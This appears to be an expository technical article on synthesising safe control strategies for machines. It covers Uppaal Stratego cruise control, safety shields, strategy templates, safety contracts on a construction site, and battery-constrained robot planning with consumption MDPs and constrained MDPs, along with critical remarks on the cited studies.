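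### Cruise control in Uppaal Stratego

*SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how Uppaal Stratego carries out these steps. The tool starts from a model with clocks, costs and probabilities, and drops the probabilities to obtain a game between the machine and its environment. The game solver Uppaal Tiga computes a permissive safe strategy for that game. Uppaal Stratego then puts the probabilities back, restricts the model to the safe actions, and uses reinforcement learning to choose among them so that the expected cost is low.

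UPPAAL's adaptive cruise control example has two cars, Ego and Front. Once a second, each car chooses whether to speed up, hold its speed or brake. Ego chooses first, so Front can choose the response that is hardest for Ego to deal with. The distance between them must stay above 5 metres. When Ego chooses its actions at random, it breaks this rule within 100 seconds in about 85% of runs.

Two queries replace random driving with a safe and efficient strategy:

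`strategy safe = control: A[] dist > 5`

`strategy safeFast = minE (D) [<=100]: <> time >= 100 under safe`

In the first query, `A[]` means "always, on every run", and `control` is the instruction to find a strategy that achieves this whatever Front does. The second query minimises the expected value of D, the distance added up over 100 seconds, and `under safe` restricts the learner to safe actions.

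The first strategy leaves Ego so much freedom that it may fall far behind or even reverse. The second follows Front closely and cuts the average distance from 138 metres to 24. The speed difference between the cars ranges from −22 to 30 under the first strategy, but only from −4 to 4 under the second. When Ego is closing in on Front, the smallest gap that the safe strategy permits grows with the square of the closing speed, as braking distance does, although the solver was given no rule for braking distance.

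A second example quantifies the trade-off between safety and travel time. A traveller has to complete a trip within 60 minutes. A bicycle takes 42 to 45 minutes. A car usually takes up to 20 minutes, but it has a 1 in 11 chance of meeting heavy traffic, which can lengthen the trip to 140 minutes. A train takes up to 35 minutes after a short wait, but it has a 1 in 11 chance of being cancelled.

| Strategy | Average trip | Arrives within 60 minutes |
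|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 28 minutes | about 97% |
| Fastest on average | 15.4 minutes | about 94% |
| Safe only | 33 minutes | always |
| Safe, then fastest | 22.4 minutes | always |

The strategy that minimises the average trip time misses the deadline more often than random choices do, so optimisation makes the trip less safe in this example. Guaranteeing that the trip meets the deadline adds 7 minutes to the average time.

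The safe strategies take some risks. They allow the traveller to try for a train, because if none comes there is still time to go home and cycle. They never allow the car, because a driver stuck in heavy traffic has no safe alternative left. The method allows an action only if a safe continuation exists after its worst outcome, so it allows the train but not the car, even though both go wrong with the same probability.

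### Between decisions, and between grid points

The cruise control game checks the distance once a second, but the cars keep moving between checks. Ashok and colleagues use a version of Euler's method, a standard way of approximating motion in small steps, to compute a guaranteed bound on where the cars can be at every moment between two decisions.

The resulting strategy is a list of 5,931,154 entries, which is hard to fit into a car's embedded computer. The main contribution of *SOS* is to turn such lists into decision trees. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as whether the distance is below some value, leading to a leaf that gives the action. Here, a tree with 2,713 nodes gives the same actions as the list, and adding tests based on the physics of the two cars reduced it to 25 nodes. In another case study, which controls two water tanks, a list of 23,182 entries was reduced to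 a tree with a single node.

Ordinary tree-learning programs label each leaf by majority, so if braking is safe in every situation that reaches a leaf and accelerating is safe in only most of them, they would allow both. Ashok and colleagues allow only actions that are safe in every situation at the leaf. They can then shrink the tree by merging neighbouring leaves and keeping the actions common to both, which preserves safety but leaves fewer actions to choose from.

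Pruning away options can worsen performance abruptly. With one pruning setting, the cruise control tree shrinks to 1,249 nodes and the accumulated distance between the cars rises from 2,627 to 4,210. A slightly stronger setting removes another 118 nodes, but the distance jumps to 14,039. In a two-room heating system, however, mild pruning lowers the cost a little. Ashok and colleagues suggest that the learner found a good strategy sooner because it had fewer options to search.

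Quantities such as speed and height take infinitely many values, so a solver that works on a finite list of states has to group them. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into a grid of small cells. A cell counts as safe if at least one action takes every point in it to safe cells. They call the resulting permissive strategy a shield, a word that other researchers also use for safety filters around learning agents.

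Their main example is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing with as few hits as possible. A strategy trained only to minimise hits never hit the ball, which came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. When they computed the shield first and trained the strategy with it in place, the player averaged 34.6 hits in 120 seconds, and the ball kept bouncing in all 10,000 runs.

A grid can make the method more cautious than the real system requires, because an action is allowed in a cell only if it is safe from every point in that cell. Brorholt and colleagues found that with large cells, the bouncing ball may have no safe action anywhere. Their working grid has 1,430,000 cells and took 218 seconds to process. Describing the ball by its energy and speed, instead of its height and speed, gave a shield with only 1,300 cells in 5 seconds. Some of the caution therefore comes from how the problem is described,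 and a better description removes it.

The tool can also declare an unsafe action safe, because it works out where a cell can lead by simulating a sample of points from it and may miss a rare outcome. The test runs meant to catch such mistakes found no failures, which puts the probability of failure below 0.053% with 99% confidence. This is strong evidence, but weaker than the proof that exact game solving provides.

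### Strategies that keep choices open

Permissive strategies are useful even when there is no cost to minimise. If a motor fails or a customer adds a requirement, a machine with several safe actions in each state can often switch to another one, while a machine with a single prescribed action needs its strategy recomputed.

For missions that go beyond safety, a list of allowed actions is not enough. A patrol robot may wait at its base today and tomorrow, but if it waits every day it never patrols. Anand and colleagues handle this with *strategy templates*, which place three sorts of rule on the transitions of a game:

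- never take this transition
- take this transition only finitely many times
- if the run keeps returning to these states, keep taking one of these transitions as well

In the example, the machine must never reach state f and must keep visiting c or d. The template forbids the move from d to e, which would make f unavoidable. It also requires the machine to keep moving on to c or d if it keeps returning to a. If the move from a to d breaks down, the machine can move from a to c instead, without the game having to be solved again.

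On a set of more than 1,400 games, with requirements added one at a time, the template-based tool took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for a leading solver that started afresh each time. When all the requirements were known at the start, the template-based tool was slower on average (60 milliseconds against 47), although it was faster in 93% of the games. In a separate test on over 200 games, most templates still worked when 30% of the transitions, picked at random, were faulty.

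However, two templates may conflict when combined even though a joint solution exists, because the rules for missions such as "visit c or d again and again" exclude some strategies that would work. Anand and colleagues give a small game in which their method finds no solution, although staying in one state would be correct. They found no such case in their benchmarks. Safety rules alone cannot cause this problem, because they exclude only unsafe strategies.

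*Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) extends templates to games with chance, and *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) extends them to games in which both players move at the same time. Phalakarn and colleagues also propose a randomised way to follow a template. Each time the machine takes a transition that it may use only finitely often, they multiply that transition's weight by a factor below 1. They conclude that the machine has probability zero of using that transition infinitely often.

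This doesn't follow, because the transition's weight stays the same between uses. A machine that returns to the state forever will eventually take the transition again, unless the weights of the alternatives keep growing. Shrinking the weight at every visit to the state, whether or not the transition is taken, would fix this. The safety part of the method is unaffected because it removes forbidden transitions completely.

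Limits on cost or probability are much harder to turn into a list of allowed actions. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) looks for the most permissive strategy that still meets such a limit, with a penalty for each action it disallows. The paper proves this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable items under a weight limit.

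Suppose a robot may run a total collision risk of 1%, and its route offers two shortcuts with a risk of 0.7% each. It can take either shortcut but not both, so whether one is acceptable depends on whether the strategy also allows the other. Under an absolute rule, by contrast, an action that leads only to states in the safe region is acceptable regardless of what else the strategy allows, so the synthesiser can delete unsafe actions one by one.

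### Safety contracts on the construction site

In the second Mälardalen study, Ali and colleagues aim to build safety into the synthesis itself. They again model a digger, a loader and a transporter, which now have to move 2,000 tons of material. A central controller starts the machines, follows their progress and ends the mission. The researchers add six safety contracts, each with a guarantee that must hold whenever its assumption holds. In the battery contract, for example, the assumption is that a machine is working with less than 20% charge, and the guarantee is that it goes to a safe state.

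| Contract | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|
| Battery | A machine keeps working with less than 20% charge |
| Charging | More than one machine waits for the occupied charger |
| Start of loading | The loader works with no transporter in place |
| End of loading | A full transporter stays in the loading position for more than one time unit |
| Pile | The digger and the loader use the pile at the same time |
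| Shutdown | No stop signal follows within a set time of success or a breach |

Some contracts become guards, which are conditions that block a transition until they are true. The loader's starting conditions, unchanged from the earlier study, are guards of this kind. A small automaton also monitors each contract and moves from "safe" to "unsafe" if the contract is breached. The central controller then stops the mission and sends the machines home. During training, simulated runs that breach a contract receive a penalty or end early, so Q-learning comes to avoid the choices that led to the breach.

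With the learned strategy, the machines moved the 2,000 tons in about 600 time units. Ali and colleagues then checked for breaches over 3,000 time units using statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from repeated simulation. Without a strategy, the machines breached the battery contract in 78 of 327 runs (24%). For the pile contract, Ali and colleagues report a breach probability between 22% and 30%, but not the number of runs. Both ends of that interval share their last four digits with the interval for the battery contract, so there may be a copying error. With the strategy, the machines breached none of the six contracts in 72 runs per query.

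This is convincing evidence that the strategy reduces breaches of the battery contract. If the true rate were still 24%, the chance of 72 clean runs in a row would be about three in a billion. It is much weaker evidence that the site is safe. Suppose each run has probability *p* of a breach. The chance of seeing none in 72 runs is (1 − *p*)⁷², and the usual 95% confidence interval extends to the value at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

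(1 − *p*)⁷² = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.05

The results are therefore compatible with a breach of the battery contract in one mission out of twenty, and the same holds for each of the other five contracts. Seventy-two is the smallest number of clean runs that brings the upper limit below 5%, so the tool probably stopped there automatically. Ali and colleagues would have needed about 3,700 clean runs per contract to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

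The comparison also does not show what the contracts contributed. Without a strategy, the machines in the simulation choose at random, and almost any sensible strategy might do better. A strategy trained only to save time might also keep the machines' batteries charged, since a machine with a flat battery moves no material. Ali and colleagues do not report a test of whether resource optimisation is unsafe, which would require training a strategy on time or energy alone, with the contract monitors running but not influencing the training, and counting the breaches.

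They write that blocked transitions and penalties eliminate unsafe runs during learning. The guards alone cannot eliminate them all. Guards apply equally to random and learned choices, so if they blocked every route to a breach, the unguided machines could not have breached the battery contract 78 times. The description of the digger suggests how these breaches happened, because it gives the digger the option to continue working when the battery is low, which the contract forbids.

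A safety-first synthesiser would delete that option wherever it might lead to a breach. The query that Ali and colleagues print only minimises expected cost. Unlike the cruise control example, which uses `control: A[]`, they have no earlier query that solves a safety game, so avoiding the remaining breaches depends on the penalties and on how thoroughly the learner explored. The study does not prove that the strategy is safe in every run, although it may well be.

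Adding the missing step would take some work because Uppaal Tiga is built for clocks that all run at the same speed, whereas the battery charge and the pile volume change at different rates. The engineers could approximate both quantities with whole numbers, as the cruise control example does for distance and speed, or divide their values into a grid, as Brorholt and colleagues do.

The same team's earlier strategy needed 915 time units for 1,000 tons, but that study used a different model, so comparing its result with the 600 time units here does not show how safety contracts affect productivity. The comparison would make the site with safety contracts about three times as productive as the one without.

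### Plans that have to work whatever the machine does

Some machines follow a fixed timetable instead of a strategy that reacts to events. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) seeks a timetable that achieves the mission and is safe under every possible behaviour of the platform, meaning the hardware and low-level software that carry out the timetable.

In their factory example, a process must include two pieces of work lasting 20 time units each. The first piece leaves a component hot, and it takes 10 time units to cool by itself or 2 if the plan includes a cooling action. If the process runs for more than 50 time units, the platform may enter a bad state. A planner that models only the mission could start the second piece immediately, but the hot component would not execute the command. If the plan waits for the component to cool by itself, the second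 piece ends at time 52, which is over the limit. Only a plan with the cooling action both works and stays safe. Because that action does not contribute to the mission goals, nothing would lead a planner without a model of the platform to include it.

Panjkovic and colleagues tried two methods. The first combines the mission and the platform into a single large formula and gives it to a solver. In the second, an ordinary planner proposes a plan and a verifier checks it against all platform behaviours. If the plan fails, the verifier finds the shortest opening sequence of actions that cannot work under any choice of timing. The planner then avoids every plan that begins with that sequence, so each check that fails also narrows the search. The second method solved 130 test problems, compared with 87 for the first, and needed between one and eight rounds.

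The guarantee depends on a user-set limit on how many steps the platform can take for each step of the plan. If the real platform can take more, the verifier may miss a bad state beyond that limit. Raising the limit makes the check more thorough but slower, and both methods solved fewer problems as the limit increased.

A fixed plan has to be more cautious than a strategy that can respond to events. The traveller in the earlier example can try for a train because he can see whether it comes, and cycle if it doesn't. If he had to commit to the train in advance, he could not guarantee arriving within the hour.

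### When only waiting is safe

The delivery robot from the first section shows the main weakness of safety-first synthesis. Both its short route (2% risk) and its long route (0.1%) might end in a collision, so the synthesiser deletes both, and the robot can only wait at the depot. It stays safe but never delivers anything. The synthesiser would delete the long route even if its risk were one in a billion.

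This objection is serious because almost any machine that moves among people has some chance of hurting someone, whether through a failed sensor, a burst tyre or a wet floor. If a model includes all such events and no way to recover from them, its safe region will often be empty or require the machine to stand still.

Part of the answer is that the delivery model treats a whole journey as a single random event, with no chance for the robot to react on the way. Suppose the entire 2% comes from people stepping out at one blind corner. A more detailed model could let the robot slow down enough there to always stop within the distance it can see. In that model, the robot would never drive into anyone, and the short route might take 5 minutes instead of 4. A person could still walk into the stationary robot, so the engineer would also have to restrict the rule to collisions that happen while the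 robot is moving.

Engineers can also assume limits on what the environment may do. The cruise control example does this by giving Front the same choice of accelerations as Ego. If Front could stop instantly, Ego would have to keep a much larger gap. The guarantee holds only while other drivers stay within the assumed limits, but engineers can compare those limits with the braking performance of real cars.

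Leaving out very unlikely events is a more drastic form of the same idea. If the engineer removes the 0.1% collision from the model, the long route becomes "safe" and the robot can deliver. The real chance of harm is at most the total probability of the events left out, provided the engineer has estimated those probabilities correctly. That may be acceptable for one delivery, but the collisions add up over thousands. Accepting this risk in effect sets a limit on the probability of harm, and it would be clearer to state that limit and give it to the synthesiser as a constraint.

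An absolute ban works best for harms that result from the machines' own choices, rather than from things no strategy can control, such as a pedestrian or a burst tyre. The digger and the loader meet at the pile only if the strategy sends both there, so a synthesiser can rule this out completely, and the site loses at most the time one machine spends waiting for the other.

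## What changes when running out of a resource is itself the danger?

On the construction site, any machine whose battery falls below 20% has to head for the charger. This single threshold is crude, because the charge a machine needs depends on where it is and what could go wrong on the way to the charger. A machine beside the charger could safely keep working at 5%, while one at the far end of a long haul road might need 30% to get back. A synthesiser can compute the right threshold for every state.

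Using less energy or fuel saves money, but a drone that runs out in flight may crash. Minimising consumption can conflict with keeping enough in reserve. A detour to a charger increases total consumption, so a strategy that only minimises consumption avoids it, even when the drone needs to recharge to get home.

### An average that strands the robot

Suppose a robot is at a junction with 6 units of charge and has to visit a customer. The drive uses 3 units. In 90% of runs it ends at the customer, 2 units from the charger. In the other 10%, a blocked passage forces the robot into a yard 5 units from the charger. The average charge it needs for the drive and the trip to the charger is

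3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.3 units

If the robot leaves with 6 units, it has enough on average. But in one run out of ten it ends up in the yard, where it has 3 units left and needs 5, so it is stranded. To be safe in every run, it needs to leave with 8 units, 3 to reach the yard and 5 to continue from there.

Each run needs either 5 or 8 units, never 5.3, so leaving with 5, 6 or 7 units carries the same 10% risk.

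Suppose the robot could also recharge first. Going uphill from the junction to the charger takes 2 units, and coming back takes 1. The detour and one delivery attempt use an average of 2 + 1 + 5.3 = 8.3 units. If the robot leaves immediately with 6 units, it uses only 5.1 on average, because a robot stranded with an empty battery consumes nothing more. A synthesiser that minimises expected consumption would therefore skip the charger.

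A limit on expected consumption doesn't solve the problem either. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2022) points out that such a limit applies to the total over a run, while a robot runs out between recharges. The limit can also rule out safe strategies, because a patrol robot that recharges a hundred times uses many times its battery capacity without ever being in danger.

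### Consumption MDPs

Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a model designed for this problem. A *consumption MDP* is an ordinary MDP with three additions:

- the amount of the resource that each action uses in each state, as a whole number
- a capacity, the most that the machine can hold
- a set of *reload states*, where the machine refills to capacity

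Each action lowers the resource level by the amount it uses, and a machine that leaves a reload state starts from full capacity. The level may reach zero but must never fall below it. Blahoudek and colleagues also assume that every cycle of actions uses some of the resource, so the machine can't put off recharging forever.

We can model the junction robot as a consumption MDP with four states: charger, junction, customer and yard. Its capacity is 10 units, and the charger is the only reload state.

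Treating refills as instant and complete is a simplification, but a reasonable one for a robot that stays plugged in until its battery is full. More general models let the battery charge a little at a time. Blahoudek and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody had a polynomial-time synthesis algorithm for those models, and that finding one would require a theoretical breakthrough.

### The least safe charge

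The algorithm first computes, for each state, the smallest charge with which the robot can reach a reload state under every possible outcome. It resembles value iteration, but uses the worst next state instead of the average:

need(s, a) = consumption(s, a) + maximum over possible next states s′ of level(s′)

level(s) = minimum over actions a of need(s, a)

The levels start at 0 for the charger and infinity everywhere else. In the first round, the customer's level becomes 2, the yard's becomes 5, and the junction's becomes 2 because the robot can drive straight to the charger. In the second round, the need for the drive to the customer becomes finite, at 3 + max(2, 5) = 8. The junction's level stays at 2 because returning to the charger needs less.

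Like the calculation of the safe region in the previous section, this one does not use the probabilities, but each state now has a minimum charge.

The algorithm also has to check for chargers that are traps. A charger is a trap if a robot leaving it with a full battery cannot be certain of reaching another charger or returning to the same one. The algorithm stops counting traps as reload states and recomputes the levels. This may turn other chargers into traps, so it repeats the check until it finds no more traps.

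### Trying again after each recharge

A robot can avoid running out of charge by shuttling between the junction and the charger, but then it makes no deliveries. The algorithm therefore computes a second set of levels, which the robot uses to determine when it has enough charge to attempt the mission.

For each action, it picks one outcome to hope for. The robot must have enough charge to continue the mission if that outcome occurs, and enough to reach a charger if any other outcome occurs. For the drive to the customer, the hoped-for outcome needs 2 units afterwards and the yard needs 5, so the robot must set out with 3 + 5 = 8. The strategy at the junction is then:

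| Charge at the junction | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | none is safe |
| 2 to 7 | return to the charger |
| 8 or more | drive to the customer |

The robot starts with a full battery of 10 units, reaches the junction with 9 and sets out from there. If it ends up in the yard, it has 6 units left, which is enough to drive to the charger and try again. The probability of three failures in a row is 1 in 1,000, and because the robot can keep retrying, it eventually completes the mission with probability 1 and is never stranded.

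In general, the algorithm keeps only reload states from which the robot has some chance of reaching the target, with or without further safe recharges on the way. Because the model is finite, that chance never falls below some fixed positive number, so the probability of failing forever is zero. For a single delivery, the algorithm also requires the robot to arrive at the customer with enough charge to get back to a charger.

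The same calculation can help an engineer choose a battery. The smallest one that works holds 9 units, because with a capacity of 8 the robot would reach the junction with 7 and could never safely set out.

The guarantee of success depends on the passage being blocked at random, but the guarantee against running out does not. An opponent who controlled the passage could block it every time. The robot would still always get back to the charger, but it might never reach the customer.

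### Why a few intervals are enough

The robot's choice at the junction has to depend on its charge, because it would never deliver if it always returned to the charger and would sometimes be stranded if it always set out. The obvious way to include the charge is to *unroll* the model, making a separate copy of each state for every possible charge. A synthesiser can then treat an empty battery like any other unsafe state.

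Unrolling takes a lot of computation when the capacity is large. A battery with 1,000 units gives 1,001 copies of each state. Measuring the same battery in units half as large roughly doubles the size of the unrolled model, although it adds only one binary digit to the capacity. Computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input, so unrolling takes exponential time.

Blahoudek and colleagues avoid the copies because more charge never makes an action less safe. If 8 units are enough to set out, so are 9 and 10. Each state therefore needs only a short list of the levels at which the best action changes, as in the table above. The robot tracks its charge with a counter and looks up the interval that contains it.

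The number of rounds is also limited. On the way to a target, the robot gains nothing by driving in a circle between two recharges or by visiting the same charger twice, since it leaves with a full battery each time. The number of rounds therefore depends on the number of states and chargers, not on the capacity. This makes the whole algorithm polynomial in the size of the model, even when the capacity is written in binary.

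### Manhattan, Mars and the ocean

The 2020 experiments included an electric car in Manhattan, between 42nd and 116th Street, with real charging stations as reload states. The car had to keep visiting a set of 100 randomly chosen target states. The consumption MDP had 7,378 states, while the unrolled version with a capacity of 95 had 527,475, about 71 times as many. Beyond that capacity, the new algorithm's running time levelled off, while the time for the unrolled model kept growing. The comparison favored unrolling because Blahoudek and colleagues timed only one part of the computation it requires.

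In another model, a helicopter recharges on a Mars rover. The charger therefore moves, and rough terrain makes its movements uncertain. On a 20 by 20 grid, the positions of the two vehicles give 160,000 states. The algorithm took less than seven minutes.

In *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints*, Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues (2021) compared their tool, FiMDP, with the model checker Storm on 15 tasks for underwater vehicles. Storm worked on the unrolled models and was faster only on the small ones, where its efficient C++ code helped. FiMDP is written in Python, so its advantage on the larger tasks probably comes from its method rather than its implementation.

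A second experiment showed a practical weakness of the basic algorithm. An underwater vehicle had to reach a target on a 20 by 20 grid with one charger. It could use weak actions, which let the current push it off course, or strong actions, which are reliable but use much more energy. The basic strategy eventually reaches the target with probability 1, but in 10,000 simulated runs the vehicle never got there within the first 200 steps.

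A guarantee of reaching the target with probability 1 sets no deadline. The basic algorithm chooses the action that needs the least charge, regardless of how likely that action is to make progress. In one small example, two actions both need 2 units of charge. One always leads to the target in two steps, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt and takes 20 steps on average. The algorithm may pick either because both need the same charge.

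Blahoudek and colleagues added two rules of thumb. When several actions need the same charge, the *goal-leaning* rule picks the one most likely to produce its desired outcome. The *threshold* rule also prevents, at first, any outcome less likely than a chosen limit from being the desired one. A further pass without the limit then determines what to do at lower charges, which preserves the guarantees.

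| Strategy | Average steps to the target |
|---|---|
| Basic | more than 200 |
| Goal-leaning | 51.27 |
| Goal-leaning, threshold 0.3 | 19.53 |
| Goal-leaning, threshold 0.5 | 15.00 |

With the highest threshold, the vehicle used strong actions almost exclusively. It arrived sooner by spending more energy per move, which is safe as long as it can always get back to the charger. Neither rule guarantees the fastest safe strategy, and the best threshold differs from one model to another.

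A later tool paper, *Fuel in Markov Decision Processes (FiMDP)* (Blahoudek, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021), reports a similar pattern in another underwater scenario. The basic strategy never reached the target within 10,000 steps. The goal-leaning strategy took about 124 steps on average, and a threshold of 0.1 cut that average to 62.

FiMDP can also divide targets among several vehicles to reduce the battery capacity each one needs. In one test with three vehicles and seven targets, a capacity of 15 was enough if one vehicle stayed idle, but 54 was necessary if each had to take at least one target. Using all three might finish the job sooner, so this is another trade-off between time and energy.

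Ajdarów and colleagues also try to minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal, for robots that cannot always tell where they are. Their method keeps a list of every state the robot might be in and allows an action only if the remaining charge is sufficient after every possible outcome from every state on the list. A search algorithm then looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost, using only allowed actions and looking up to a fixed number of steps ahead. The robot must know its charge, but a gauge with a known maximum error is acceptable because the method can subtract that error from the reading. The method's drawback is that the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of states.

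### Warehouses where people interfere

Blahoudek and colleagues' algorithm determines whether a mission can succeed with probability 1. Many missions can't, and some events have no known probability. In *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty*, Yin, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for the strategy most likely to succeed in such cases.

The example is a vehicle that carries goods between warehouses while people sometimes redirect it. Each *set* of possible next states has a probability, and once chance selects a set, nature, the imaginary player from the first section, picks a state from it. When the vehicle tries to drive from warehouse 2 to warehouse 7, the set is {7, 5} with probability 0.8 and {6, 5} with probability 0.2. Warehouse 5 is in both sets because a person may send the vehicle there at any time.

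The value of a state is the probability of success that the vehicle can guarantee from it:

V(s) = maximum over actions a of Σ P(set Θ given s, a) × minimum over s′ in Θ of V(s′)

Suppose the vehicle can guarantee success with probability 1 from warehouse 7, 0.9 from warehouse 6 and 0.95 from warehouse 5. Nature then picks 5 from the first set and 6 from the second, so the drive leads to success with probability at least 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.94.

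Yin and colleagues return to unrolling to account for the battery. They combine the model with an automaton for the mission, copy every state for each charge level, and disable any action that needs more charge than the vehicle has left. Value iteration with the formula above then gives the best strategy.

Their faster method prunes the model first. It explores outward from the starting state and records the smallest amount of charge that the vehicle can have used since its last recharge when it arrives in each state. If an action would exceed the capacity even then, the method deletes it, along with any state that the vehicle can no longer reach. The experiments use several vehicles in networks of 4 to 16 warehouses:

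| Warehouses | States, unrolled | States, pruned first | Seconds, unrolled | Seconds, pruned first | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 858 | 275 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.883 |
| 8 | 3,762 | 1,494 | 9.76 | 6.94 | 0.882 |
| 12 | 8,778 | 3,606 | 63.37 | 41.93 | 0.811 |
| 16 | 15,906 | 6,618 | 246.73 | 193.29 | 0.811 |

Pruning cuts solving time by 58% in the smallest network but only 22% in the largest. With pruning, a network with four times as many warehouses takes almost 900 times as long to solve.

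Some of the saving may also come from an inefficient baseline. By definition, the unrolled model contains only the combinations of place, charge and mission progress that the vehicles can reach. The smallest network has 26 states before unrolling, and the reported 858 is 26 × 11 × 3, so the program seems to have generated every combination of those states with 11 charge levels and 3 automaton states. A program that followed the definition would leave out unreachable combinations without any pruning.

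Yin and colleagues also state that every path through the pruned model stays within the battery's capacity. This is wrong when a vehicle reaches a state with less charge than it would have in the best case. The error does not affect the computed probabilities, because the team unrolls the model after pruning it, and unrolling tracks the actual charge.

A more serious problem is that their guarantee allows a vehicle to be stranded. They aim for a vehicle that never runs out of energy, but their definition only requires that it never uses more than its capacity between recharges, so a vehicle that stops short of a charger still meets it. Suppose the junction robot had a capacity of 6 and started with a full battery. It could drive to the customer, succeed with probability 0.9, and otherwise stop in the yard with 3 units left and no way to reach the charger. This strategy would count as feasible,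 and the best available, although it strands the robot in one run out of ten.

Blahoudek and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the robot can continue forever, so it must always be able to reach another charger. Yin and colleagues could add the same requirement quite easily. The calculation of the lowest safe charge already assumes the worst outcome, so it would only need to treat every state in every set as a possible next state. The probabilities of success might then be lower than those in the table.

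### Obstacles and uncertain consumption

In the basic consumption MDP, "safe" refers only to the resource, so a strategy can count as safe even if it lets a fully charged robot drive off a ledge. FiMDP can account for other hazards through the mission formula, which may require the robot to visit one area and never enter another. The formula has to hold with probability 1, so the probability of entering the forbidden area must be zero.

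Yin and colleagues also put obstacles into the mission formula, but they only maximise the probability that the formula holds. In the smallest network, the vehicles deliver the goods without entering a closed warehouse with a guaranteed probability of 0.883. The remaining 0.117 may include both failed deliveries and entries into closed warehouses, so running into an obstacle counts the same as failing to deliver. They treat collisions between vehicles more strictly, disabling any action that would lead to one.

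The basic model also gives each action a fixed consumption, but real consumption varies with traffic, wind and temperature. The Manhattan experiment therefore gives each stretch of road three possible consumption values, each with its own probability. A transition between two intersections first leads at random to one of three dummy states, one for each value, and the action there consumes that amount. The minimum safe charge then allows for the highest of the three values on every stretch.

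This can be very cautious on long trips. Suppose a route has 20 stretches, each of which uses 1 unit of charge with probability 0.9 and 2 units with probability 0.1. The average need is 22 units, but the safe need is 40. If the stretches are independent, the chance of using all 40 is 1 in 10²⁰, and 26 units would be enough in all but about one run in 400. However, the stretches may not be independent, since a headwind can raise consumption on all of them at once, and then 26 units could easily be too little. Even 40 units protect the vehicle only if no stretch ever uses more than 2.

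Other researchers accept a small risk of running out. Shi, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process*, plan for a drone that uses a random amount of energy and recharges on a moving ground vehicle. They minimise its expected travel time while keeping the probability of running out below a limit set by the user. *Risk-aware Resource Allocation for Multiple UAVs-UGVs Recharging Rendezvous* (2022) extends the problem to several drones, and notes that earlier work usually assumed fixed energy consumption or used its expected value. It also explains that some risk may be acceptable because a drone that is about to run out can land and wait for a person to retrieve it, which is expensive but much less serious than a crash.

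A larger charge reserve helps a robot meet unexpected demand, but it can also age the battery faster. In *Robust Optimal Task Planning to Maximize Battery Life* (2025), a mobile robot's battery ages more slowly when charged to about 55% instead of the baseline 80%. The planner limits the probability of falling below the minimum charge to 2% for each task and chooses a higher charging target when consumption is more uncertain. In the reported results, most tasks stay well below the 2% limit, but a few approach or exceed it.

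## Can a strategy be optimised under a limit on the chance of harm?

Under an absolute ban on collisions, the delivery robot waits at its depot because both of its routes carry some risk. If its owner accepts a 1% chance of a collision per delivery, the robot can set out, and a synthesiser can efficiently compute the fastest strategy within that limit. That strategy can look strange, since it may pick its route at random and may offset a large risk in some runs with a small risk in others.

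### Planning by expected visits

In a constrained MDP, the synthesiser minimises the expected total of one cost while keeping the expected total of every other cost under a limit. This form can also limit the probability of a collision. A collision ends the delivery robot's run, so the expected number of collisions equals that probability.

Ordinary value iteration doesn't work under a limit on the chance of harm. It picks the best action in each state separately, but the risk the robot is allowed to take in one state depends on the risk it takes in others. Kurano and Huang name Lagrange multipliers and linear programming as two usual methods in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

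The unknowns in the linear programme are the numbers x(s, a), each of which is the expected number of times per run that the robot takes action a in state s. The synthesiser has to

minimise Σ cost(s, a) × x(s, a)

subject to three conditions:

- for each state s in which the run continues, Σ x(s, a) over all actions a = start(s) + Σ P(s given s′ and a′) × x(s′, a′)
- Σ risk(s, a) × x(s, a) ≤ δ
- no x(s, a) is negative

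Here start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others, and risk(s, a) is the probability that the action immediately causes a collision. The first condition requires the robot to leave each state as often as it enters it. The second is the safety limit. Standard solvers solve such programmes in time polynomial in the size of the model. To turn the solution into a strategy, the synthesiser divides each x(s, a) by the total over all actions in state s, which gives the probability of taking action a in that state.

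For the delivery robot, only the depot matters. The bookkeeping condition reduces to x(short) + x(long) = 1, since the robot sets out exactly once. Waiting only adds time, so x(wait) is 0. The synthesiser then minimises 4x(short) + 7x(long) subject to

0.02 × x(short) + 0.001 × x(long) ≤ 0.01

The short route is faster, so the best strategy takes it with the highest probability the limit allows, 0.009/0.019, or about 0.47. The average trip then takes 5.6 minutes. Without randomising, the robot would always have to take the long route, which takes 7 minutes and carries a tenth of the permitted risk.

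The amount of randomness stays small in larger models. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) shows that models with discounted costs have optimal strategies that make only a limited number of random choices in any run, and that the limit depends on the number of constraints. The delivery robot has one constraint and tosses one weighted coin. Its owner could get the same averages without a coin by sending nine of every nineteen deliveries by the short route.

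### The price behind a limit

When each collision carried a penalty, the robot's choice of route switched at a penalty of about 158 minutes (exactly 3/0.019). No penalty value singles out the 47% mixture, because one route is strictly better above or below that threshold. At the threshold, both routes have an expected total of about 7.2 minutes, so every mixture ties, including always taking the short route, which breaks the limit.

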